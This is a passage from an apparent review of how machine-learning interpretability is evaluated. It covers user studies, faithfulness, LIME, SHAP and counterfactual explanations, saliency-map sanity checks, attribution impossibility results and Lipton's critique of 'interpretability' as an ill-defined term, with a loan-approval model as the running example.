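- An explanation that showed a similar known case raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 10 points, with a margin of error almost as large.

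The study made 20 such comparisons, so about one would have passed the usual significance threshold by chance even if no explanation worked. The students also got a second look at the examples, which might have helped them without any explanation. But the margins of error were wide enough that the study could have missed real benefits of the other methods.

In one failure, a method gave the presence of the word "bittersweet" as the condition for the network's positive judgment of a review. Students had to predict whether the output would change when several words, including "bittersweet", were changed. The explanation applied only when that word was present, so it didn't help with this prediction. After seeing explanations from the various methods, students answered correctly 7 times out of 13.

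Students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions of the system's outputs. An explanation that combined four methods got some of the best ratings but did not clearly improve predictions. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing users' predictions.

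### Experiments from 2026

People can sometimes predict a model well while being wrong about how it works. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people jagged curves and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would label each one A or B. The label depended on whether a short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a highlight showed people where to look. The researchers varied how much the highlight overlapped that stretch: 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

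Participants shown a perfect highlight averaged 69%, where guessing would give 50%. Only 23 of the 51 scored 80% or more. Of those 23, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Some may have known more than they could put into words, but a good forward-simulation score doesn't guarantee that someone can say what the model is doing. Feeling that one understands the model is even weaker evidence of understanding it. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group averaged only 53%.

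In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared a linear model's weights with a decision tree as explanations of a neural network. Their 340 participants predicted the network's classifications of mushrooms or wines from six features. On mushrooms, people looking at the tree were right 79% of the time, and people looking at the weights 66%. On wines, when people had to work from memory, those who had learned the weights did better, by 72% to 64%. The best format seems to depend on the data and on whether people can keep the explanation in view.

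Participants also had to change one feature to reverse the network's output. On wines, they succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with the tree. Every participant was given an explanation, so the study doesn't show how much either format helps compared with no explanation. The researchers excluded 300 recruits who failed a comprehension check, so the results may overstate how well the general public would do.

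Neither study overturns the earlier findings. Explanations help some people with some models, but many people perform close to chance even when the explanation is perfectly accurate.

### Whether proxies track human understanding

The most common proxies for interpretability measure a model's size, for example by its number of features, the depth of a tree or its sparsity (how few of its weights differ from zero). Large differences in size seem to affect how well people can follow a model. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 participants simple models to work through. Participants were less accurate when a model required more operations, both when they calculated an output and when they predicted the effect of a small change to the input.

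Smaller differences may not matter. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between trees of depth two and three, or between linear models with three and six non-zero weights. Counting features is a reasonable way to distinguish the loan model from one with a million features, but this study provides no evidence that cutting six features to three makes a model easier to understand.

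A proxy can also rank models in the wrong order. In the first two house-price experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, behind even those who saw no formula. Scoring models by whether their formulas were visible would have ranked the visible eight-feature model above the models with hidden formulas. Size is also hard to compare across types of model. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few example cases, since a single case can contain much more information than a feature.

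For post hoc explanations, researchers often use automatic measures of faithfulness, or how correctly an explanation describes what produced the output. Baer and colleagues review earlier studies that compared these scores with people's performance on images. One, by Colin and others, found no clear link between the scores and how well people predicted a model's behavior. On some datasets, people made worse predictions with the explanations that scored better. The earlier studies compared methods that also differed in appearance and complexity, so the cause of their results is hard to identify.

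Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the position of the highlight. Average accuracy fell from 69% to 54% when the overlap dropped from 100% to 70%, but a further drop to 55% made no meaningful difference. The result for 85% was inconclusive. Raising a faithfulness score may therefore help people only in part of its range.

A newer proxy replaces the human participant with a language model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a two-phase test in which a predictor model answers first without the explanation and then with it, much as Hase and Bansal's students did. This test is cheap to run, but the score depends on which model makes the predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tried five predictors and found that explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weaker ones and misled the stronger ones. A developer could make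 the same explanations score well or badly by choosing a different predictor. Every such proxy needs to be checked against people, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) did this by running a human study to see how well its automated judges matched the participants.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a simulated user that forgets things and weighs accuracy against effort. After they fitted it to their participants, its average accuracy in forward simulation was typically within about 2 percentage points of the participants'. They recommend using it to find problems in a design before a human study, but not to replace the study.

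### Judging interpretability by what it makes possible

Few people want to predict a model's output for its own sake. Jessica Hullman argues in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that anyone proposing an explanation method should specify a decision it will improve. She points out that because a feature attribution is calculated from a case's features and the model's prediction, a perfectly rational person who already had both would learn nothing about the case from it. Real people may benefit because they don't extract all the information from the features on their own.

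Researchers can use this to check whether a task is worth testing. Suppose 95% of loan applicants repay and their records barely distinguish them from the rest. A loan officer who approves everyone will then do almost as well as anyone could, and no explanation of individual cases can help much. If an experiment on this task found no benefit, the reason would be that the task left little room for improvement. Hullman therefore wants researchers to calculate the largest possible improvement first, and then run a randomised experiment to see how much of it people achieve.

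In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make a similar demand of research on neural networks. They call such research actionable if its findings guide decisions people would not otherwise have made and those decisions serve a goal outside interpretability. They grade the research on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, which is how much evidence there is that the action works.

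For the pneumonia model, a warning that it might be unsafe for some patients has low concreteness, while a recommendation to delete its asthma term has high concreteness. Validating that recommendation would require evidence that deleting the term improves decisions about whom to admit. Orgad and colleagues give high ratings for both concreteness and validation to a study in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to human players.

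They also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives, not just with each other. They cite a benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. For explanations aimed at users, they recommend testing whether people perform better with them, and cite a 2025 study by Spillner and others as a sign that people often don't.

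Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set three standards for interpretations of a model. An interpretation should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism across repeated runs and on different kinds of input. It should also be predictive, so that researchers can use it to anticipate how the model will behave in untested conditions.

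The main example is a translation model whose training texts mention only male doctors. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish, but they can't tell whether it responds to doctors or to men. If it responds to doctors, the model is biased. Both interpretations fit the training texts equally well, but they predict different behavior on a text with a female doctor.

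Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate concepts | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base predictions on concepts that experts have defined | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show how strongly a network weights each part of its input | No | No | No |
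| Probes, which test whether a network's internal activity encodes some property | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are judgements, not the results of a single experiment. The loan formula would pass easily, because anyone can take a new applicant and check whether one more late payment lowers the score by 0.8.

### When usefulness and understanding come apart

One objection to judging interpretability by its usefulness is that people can understand a model without using it better, or fix it without understanding it. In the house-price experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, but they didn't make better use of it. An engineer might also stop a fault by switching off part of a network and be wrong about why that worked. Orgad and colleagues argue that successful applications are evidence that a finding is real, which is fair, but such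 evidence can be weak. Lee and colleagues note that several different internal features can appear to control the same behaviour, so a successful intervention may not identify the true cause.

Usefulness can also take years to appear. Orgad and colleagues discuss the researcher David Bau's defence of curiosity-driven work, in which he argues that nobody knows yet which techniques will turn out to be useful. Their paper includes an example, a 2021 study that described certain layers of a language model as a kind of memory. The study recommended no particular action, but other researchers later used the idea to edit facts stored in models. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work has value and say they do not expect all research to be immediately actionable.

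A reader's comment on Hullman's post raises a different problem. In its hypothetical example, an AI counsellor correctly advises a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it, and explains that the physics department mistreats women. She might enrol anyway, out of indignation. The explanation would then have made her decision worse, as measured by her chance of regret, but it would also have told her something she had good reason to want to know. Hullman agrees that explanations can be valuable when the stated objective is wrong or incomplete. This seriously limits any test based on such an objective, because Lipton traced much of the demand for interpretability to objectives like these.

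## Whether an explanation is true to the model

Users can like an explanation, and even benefit from it, when it is wrong about how the model works. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness (how true it is to the model) from its plausibility (how convincing people find it). Many earlier papers had conflated the two.

An explanation can sound sensible without being true to the model, or the reverse. For example, developers can train a text generator on human-written explanations and then use it to comment on a classifier's decisions. The comments will sound sensible, but nothing in this training connects them to what the classifier did. The pneumonia rule about asthma correctly described how its model scored patients, but it made no medical sense.

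A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the explanations that looked better, even though the highlighting doesn't reflect how the classifier works. A judge who believed such an explanation of a defendant's reoffending score could be worse off than one with no explanation.

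Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to test faithfulness without relying on human opinion, since anyone who knew the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. One alternative is erasure, which tests an explanation by deleting words from the input. Deleting the words the explanation ranks as most important should change the output, and deleting the lowest-ranked words should not. Jacovi and Goldberg would also apply such tests to supposedly interpretable models.

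### Three explanations of one refusal

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one output of any classifier in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text, greying out patches of an image or nudging the numbers in a loan application.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original. The usual formula is exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
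4. Fit a linear formula with only a few features to the model's outputs, so that the nearest copies count most. The weights in this formula are the explanation.

The refused applicant had a 33% probability of repayment. Using very small changes to the inputs, LIME would produce a formula in which an extra thousand of income adds about 0.9 percentage points to that probability, an extra point of debt ratio subtracts 1.1, and a late payment subtracts 18. This is a good approximation, because removing the late payment would actually raise the probability by 19 points. For an applicant with a 95% chance of repaying, LIME would put the effect of a late payment at only about 4 points, so its weights for one person do not carry over to another.

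SHAP compares the model's output for the applicant with a baseline. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The baseline is the model's average output, which is the expected output when nothing is known about the applicant. SHAP then adds the applicant's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. The size of a change can depend on which features have already been added, so SHAP averages each feature's change over every possible order (six orders for three features).

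Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50 thousand, a debt ratio of 20% and 0.5 late payments, which gives log-odds of +0.6. In a linear model the order makes no difference if the features are treated as independent, and each attribution is the weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average:

- Income: 0.04 × (40 − 50) = −0.4
- Debt ratio: −0.05 × (30 − 20) = −0.5
- Late payments: −0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.4

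These add up to −1.3, which is exactly the gap between the average applicant's +0.6 and the refused applicant's −0.7.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind that add up to the model's output, give nothing to a missing feature, and never reduce a feature's share if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. But the proof assumes a rule for what the model outputs when only part of the input is known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't determine which rule to use, and that the choice matters. If the lender compared the refused applicant with someone who had the same income and debt ratio but no late payments, the attributions would be 0 for income, 0 for debt ratio and −0.8 for late payments.

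A counterfactual explanation needs no baseline. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refuses someone who earns £30,000 but would have approved them at £45,000. To find such a change, a computer searches for the input closest to the original that gives the desired output. The refused applicant could have got the loan with no late payment, an income of 57.5 thousand or a debt ratio of 16%.

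The SHAP attributions do not show this. Moving any one feature to its average value would leave the score between −0.3 and −0.2, which is still a refusal. Clearing the late payment works because it brings the applicant down to zero late payments, below the average of 0.5.

Which change counts as closest depends on how one compares a thousand of income with a late payment. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies. If incomes typically vary by 15 thousand, debt ratios by 10 points and late payments by one, the three changes come to about 1.2, 1.4 and 1, so clearing the late payment is the smallest. If incomes typically varied by 20 thousand, the raise would be the smallest.

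The choice of distance measure made a large difference in their own experiment, which used a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades. For one student with an above-average prediction, they asked what would have produced an average one. A simple distance measure gave an impossible previous grade average of −1.6 and a slightly lower entrance exam score. The measure they recommend did not change the grade average and lowered the exam score from 48 to 32.4. Both counterfactuals are true of the network, and anyone can check them by running the network on the changed inputs. A counterfactual can therefore be perfectly faithful to a model's behaviour without describing the model's internal workings.

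### Two rules with the same attributions

Attributions can also be correct by their own definition without showing the rule a model follows. Suppose one lender approves only applicants who have both a high income and no late payments, while another approves applicants who meet either condition. In the table, 1 means approval and 0 means refusal.

| Applicant | AND model | EITHER model |
|---|---|---|
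| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| High income only | 0 | 1 |
| No late payments only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of high income, for an applicant with both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of no late payments, for an applicant with both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values compare an applicant who has both features with a baseline applicant who has neither. In the AND model, the feature added first contributes 0 and the one added second contributes 1. In the EITHER model, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so its average contribution is 0.5 in both models. Yet if the applicant made a late payment, the lender using the AND model would refuse them, while the lender using the EITHER model would still approve them.

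The two models can get different scores if we choose a different baseline. If half of all applicants have high incomes and, independently, half have no late payments, each feature gets 0.375 in the AND model and 0.125 in the EITHER model. But an applicant who received only the two numbers from one lender would struggle to work out the rule. A counterfactual explanation makes the difference clear, because the applicant would lose the loan after one change under the AND rule but only after two under the EITHER rule.

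### Sanity checks on saliency maps

People have often judged saliency maps by whether they highlight sensible parts of an image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what a network had learned. In one test, they replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects, with random ones, block by block from the output end, until all 17 blocks were random. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal as the weights are replaced.

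The simplest maps changed. These show the gradient, which is how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Maps from a method called GradCAM also changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, stayed almost the same however many blocks were random, and so did maps from a combination of guided backpropagation and GradCAM. The researchers got similar results with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

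A second test used networks that had memorised more than 95% of a training set with shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Their gradient maps again differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

A third group of methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the actual image. After the researchers randomised several blocks of Inception, the method's maps still showed the outline of a bird. The method multiplies the gradients by the image, so the bird remains visible even if the gradients are noise. But when the researchers distinguished pixels that counted for the label from those that counted against it, the ranking of the pixels had almost no correlation with the original ranking. Some of the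 maps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a tool that uses no trained model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, showing that the results of the randomisation test depend on the images used. When an image contains only a digit on a blank background, a map has little else to highlight, so maps from trained and random networks may look similar mainly because of the task rather than the method. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed a modified test that used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed from those of a random network.

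The original test is therefore weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than it first seemed. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method is faithful, because a method that turned a network's weights into meaningless patterns would pass too. Both papers still support the conclusion that nobody can tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it.

### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One interviewee described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

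The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the records of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven features in roughly opposite orders. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between integrated gradients and another gradient method was 0.001.

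Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong, because they measure different things. It arises even for the refused applicant, whose model is completely transparent:

| Method | Income | Debt ratio | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: effect of one more unit | +0.04 | −0.05 | −0.8 |
| Gradient × input: the term in the formula | +1.6 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| SHAP: difference from the average applicant | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

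Each row ranks a different feature first, and income changes sign between rows, but all nine numbers are correct. Income can have either sign because more income would help this applicant, while their current income is below average. People go wrong when they read a number as the answer to a question that the method doesn't address.

Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. More recently, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that eight either had not checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were. They also used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024, and found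 that only 56% claimed to test faithfulness.

### What attributions cannot show

The two lenders are an example of a much more general problem. Someone might use an attribution to work out how a model behaves near a particular input, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for a large class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, this may work no better than guessing.

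The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Linearity means if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model.

The feature must also be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include some values outside the range the person is asking about. Finally, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine whatever behaviour the person is testing for near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour further away. Reasonably large neural networks meet this last condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

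A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose an applicant has an income of 40 thousand and the baseline is 50 thousand. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 40 minus the score at 50. In one model, the score rises steadily from −0.7 to −0.3 between these incomes. In another, it falls from −0.7 to −0.9 at 45 thousand and then climbs to −0.3. Income gets an attribution of −0.4 in both models, but a small raise would help the applicant in the first and hurt them in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such a pair can be built for any two local behaviours a person wants to tell apart.

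Formally, a complete and linear method has specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding it absent, each measured on the least favourable model in the set. Such a method therefore cannot guarantee a better combination than flipping a coin, which gives 0.5 for each.

This is a worst case, and trained networks might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training 10 networks on each. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close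 to guessing.

They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on enough altered inputs to find out. In one of their examples, testing whether a model responds to any of 10 features takes roughly 20,000 runs to reach over 90% sensitivity with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. A computer can often complete that many runs quickly. Searching for a counterfactual explanation is a similar approach.

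*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof has been checked by computer in the language Lean. It needs only two models of similar accuracy that rely on a pair of correlated features in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must change when retraining produces the other, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. Leaving the two features unranked avoids this problem but makes the ranking incomplete. The result limits rankings across retrained models, and does not rule out describing a single fixed model correctly.

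### Whether accounts of internal mechanisms do better

Mechanistic interpretability avoids some of these problems. If a circuit reproduces a network's output on every input, researchers can tell whether the network follows the AND rule or the EITHER rule, because the two rules give different outputs. But different mechanisms can produce identical outputs, so an account of a network's internals could match its behaviour perfectly and still describe the wrong mechanism.

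Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network could compute this by checking whether at least one input is on and ruling out the case where both are, or by detecting "first but not second" and "second but not first" separately.

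Researchers usually explain a network in one of two ways. Some find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its parts. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that did this without error, and several consistent interpretations of each. Others start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that implement it. To check a match, they change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the neurons, and see whether the two outputs agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms on the XOR network, and each matched perfectly in several different places.

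The results show that an explanation can score perfectly on these tests without being the only one. The networks were tiny and their tasks simple, so the results do not show how many rival explanations a large language model would allow. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether uniqueness matters. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network might be satisfied with any explanation that works.

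A 2026 paper argues that many claims about mechanisms are stronger than their evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims by a three-level scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and use a language model's refusal of harmful requests as their example:

- At the first level, researchers find that activity in some layer predicts whether the model will refuse. This shows that information about refusal is present there, but an earlier layer might be causing both the activity and the refusal.
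- At the second, they change the activity and the model refuses more or less often. This shows that the change has an effect on the prompts they tested. It does not show that they have found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the effect would persist with new kinds of prompt.
- At the third, they take a specific prompt that the model wrongly answered and ask what change in activity would have made it refuse.

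Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence from one level cannot support a claim at a higher one, and that researchers often overlook this. For example, researchers commonly label a concept found by a sparse autoencoder by writing a description and checking whether it predicts when the concept is active. This is first-level evidence, but they then make the higher-level claim that the network uses the concept. Descriptions can score well even when the structure they describe is random, much like the saliency maps that changed little when a network's weights were randomised.

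They consider third-level claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. This may be too pessimistic for simple cases, because researchers can run a network on the same prompt with and without a change to its activity, whereas they can't observe a patient with and without a drug under identical conditions. It is harder to show that the activity they changed corresponds only to the concept they named.

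### Whether an unfaithful explanation can still give understanding

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, object that LIME and SHAP only rationalise decisions after the fact and do not reveal how the model works. If a bank refuses an applicant, LIME fits a linear formula that would also have refused him. That formula approximates the model only for cases close to his, so a different applicant would get a different formula.

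The philosopher Will Fleisher replies to this kind of objection in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). He compares explanation methods to idealised scientific models, which misrepresent what they describe but still help people understand it. For instance, physicists treat gas molecules as points that take up no space, which is false but helps them understand why pressure rises with temperature. If a false model can give genuine understanding of a gas, an explanation that works differently from a black box might also give genuine understanding of the black box.

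Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a neural network has one true division into parts. Biologists, similarly, can study an animal through its organs, its cells or its molecules. They argue that researchers should choose between divisions by how well each supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This is a good answer to the worry that a network can have several explanations at different levels of detail. It is a weaker answer to Méloux and colleagues, who held the goal and the type of explanation fixed and still found explanations that contradicted each other.

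Jacovi and Goldberg take a technical approach and reach a position close to Fleisher's. Like Rudin, they expect any explanation simpler than its model to be wrong somewhere. But they propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks or groups of similar inputs, and asking whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

Fleisher's defence is more convincing when people know where an idealisation breaks down. Physicists know that treating molecules as points causes serious errors at high pressure. Developers can similarly measure how well LIME's linear formula fits the altered copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users the result. But someone given two Shapley values of 0.5 isn't told that two opposite rules could each have produced them.

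How closely an explanation must match the model also depends on what someone wants to do with it. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers and had nothing to do with religion. Approximate weights were enough to expose this fault, and the researchers could confirm it in the training data, where 99% of the posts containing that word were about atheism. The refused applicant needs more precision. Clearing the late payment would add 0.8 to a score of −0.7, so an explanation that put the effect at 0.65 would wrongly suggest that clearing it was not enough to get the loan.

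## The charge that interpretability is ill-defined

Lipton drew a harsh conclusion from the number of meanings that researchers give to interpretability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, he considers why so many papers call a model interpretable without defining the word. Perhaps everyone agrees on the definition and nobody has bothered to write it down. Or perhaps the term is ill-defined, in which case claims that use it have a "quasi-scientific character". Lipton decided that the literature supports the second possibility. His argument has four steps:

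1. Researchers use "interpretable" for several different properties.
2. A model can have some of these properties and lack others.
3. Nobody can test a claim that a model is interpretable unless it is clear which property the claim is about.
4. Many published claims leave this unclear, so they only look scientific.

### How well the argument holds up

Few people would dispute the first step, but several properties can still belong to one concept. Doctors use the word "healthy", for example, even though it covers the heart, the lungs and much else. All the definitions of interpretability likewise have something to do with people understanding a model. But this shared idea is too general to settle hard cases, such as whether a linear model with a million features is interpretable.

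Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, supports the second step by arguing that whether a linear model is interpretable depends on what the word means. The model is interpretable if the word means simple. It may be interpretable, with the help of post hoc methods, if the word means able to explain its actions in words. It is not interpretable if the word means able to explain what in the world its predictions depend on. The answers are nearly the opposite for a human decision-maker. A loan officer's brain is complex, but the officer can explain how losing a job makes it harder to repay a loan.

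The third step is too strong. Ambiguity makes a claim untestable only when the different meanings give different answers. The loan model with three features is interpretable under almost every definition, so a reader can check the lender's claim without knowing which definition the lender had in mind. But the meanings do give different answers in most of the cases that people argue about, including large linear models, deep trees, and networks with post hoc explanations. Even then, context sometimes shows which meaning is intended. If a paper reports how often participants predicted a model's output, readers can tell what "interpretable" means there even if the paper never defines it.

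The fourth step depends on how many papers leave "interpretable" undefined, and Lipton gave no count. It is also a criticism of what papers claim, not of the methods they use. The developers who used LIME to discover that their classifier relied on message headers found a real fault, however "interpretable" is defined.

Lipton proposes a fairly modest remedy, which is that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should choose a specific definition. If they mean that the model is transparent, they can show this directly. If they mean that its outputs can be explained post hoc, they should state what the explanations are meant to achieve and give evidence that they achieve it.

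### Ambiguity, vagueness and dependence on an audience

Critics who call interpretability ill-defined may have any of three complaints in mind, and only one of them is Lipton's.

A word is ambiguous if it has several separate meanings. "Interpretable," for example, can mean simulatable or decomposable, and a writer can fix this ambiguity by choosing one.

A word is vague if it has one meaning but no sharp boundary. Simulatability is vague because it requires that a person be able to work out the model's output in "reasonable" time. Lipton admits that this is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. If each multiplication takes ten seconds, a person can work through a linear model with about 60 features in ten minutes, or one with about 14,400 in a 40-hour week. The loan model is simulatable under both limits and the model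 with a million features is simulatable under neither, so many cases are clear even though the term is vague.

A term that depends on an audience can often still be well defined, as long as the writer names the audience. "Readable" has a definition, even though a page of Portuguese is readable to some people and not to others.

Someone who says "this model is interpretable" may be making all three mistakes. They could avoid them by saying "most loan officers can work out this model's output by hand within ten minutes", which a lender could test in an afternoon.

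### Suitcase words

Two years after his original paper, Lipton returned to the subject as part of a wider complaint about how machine-learning researchers write. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) class interpretability as a suitcase word, a term Marvin Minsky coined for words that pack many meanings together. Minsky's examples included "consciousness" and "emotion", which may cover mental processes with no single cause or origin. The danger is that two papers using such a word can appear to discuss the same thing when the word means something different in each.

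"Generalisation" shows how this can mislead people. Technically, a model generalises if it performs well on test examples as well as training examples. In everyday use, the word suggests that the model will also work on a different population or outside the laboratory. Readers who confuse the two senses will overestimate what the model can do.

Lipton and Steinhardt object to using suitcase words in technical arguments, for instance by putting "intelligence" into an equation as if it were a single number. They don't want to ban the words, since a suitcase word may reflect a broader concept that unites its meanings. "Artificial intelligence", for example, is a good name for a university department. By the same reasoning, "interpretability" is a reasonable name for a workshop but a poor label for a column of scores.

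They also warn about technical terms with suggestive everyday meanings. "Reading comprehension" was once a grand challenge for AI, but researchers now use the term for making accurate predictions on particular datasets. Defining a term precisely can therefore make a problem look easier than it is. If researchers defined interpretability as having few non-zero weights, they could report steady progress without helping anyone understand a model.

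### Krishnan's case for other remedies

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further than Lipton and questions whether machine learning has an important black-box problem at all.

Krishnan first argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Lipton's remedy is to choose a definition, but Krishnan points out that without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a formal definition captures it. A researcher can define an interpretable model as one with fewer than ten features and then show that a model qualifies, but this doesn't establish whether the definition is good.

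Her second argument is that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. There may be other ways to achieve these aims, and researchers overlook them if they treat interpretability as the goal rather than as one possible means. For example, a lender could test for discrimination without reading its model's formula, by comparing the model's error rates for men and women or by resubmitting old applications with only the applicant's sex changed.

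Interpretation may not give people what they want, because an account of what caused an output does not necessarily justify it. In a summary of the paper, Pedeferri (2021) quotes Krishnan, who compares this to asking a person why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons are firing.

Krishnan's second argument is more persuasive, but it works best when people already know which dangers to test for, since a list of separate tests would miss the others. The researchers on the pneumonia project didn't set out to check whether the models underestimated the risk to asthmatics. They noticed the problem because they could read the rules.

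The two arguments are also in some tension. Claiming that a lender can detect discrimination without interpretability requires at least a rough idea of what interpretability is. Krishnan may not regard this as a serious problem, since she says she has not made "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

### The dispute over "mechanistic"

Some researchers hoped to avoid the vagueness of older methods by studying the mechanisms inside networks, but their own label has become ambiguous. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of "mechanistic interpretability":

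- In the narrow technical sense, it means finding causal mechanisms inside a network that explain how it gets from input to output.
- In the broad technical sense, it means any research that describes a model's internals.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it means work by a particular community of researchers, many of whom came to the subject through AI safety.
- In the broad cultural sense, it means all research on AI interpretability, especially the interpretability of language models.

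The discovery of induction heads, components that work together to continue a repeated pattern, is an example of interpretability in the narrow technical sense. Given the text "ABABA", one component finds earlier occurrences of "A" and another attends to what came next, which helps the model predict "B". A study that only finds a correlation between a neuron's activity and some kind of text does not qualify. Some researchers want an even stricter definition, under which an explanation must trace the whole causal path from input to output. That would exclude induction heads, which are only one part of the path.

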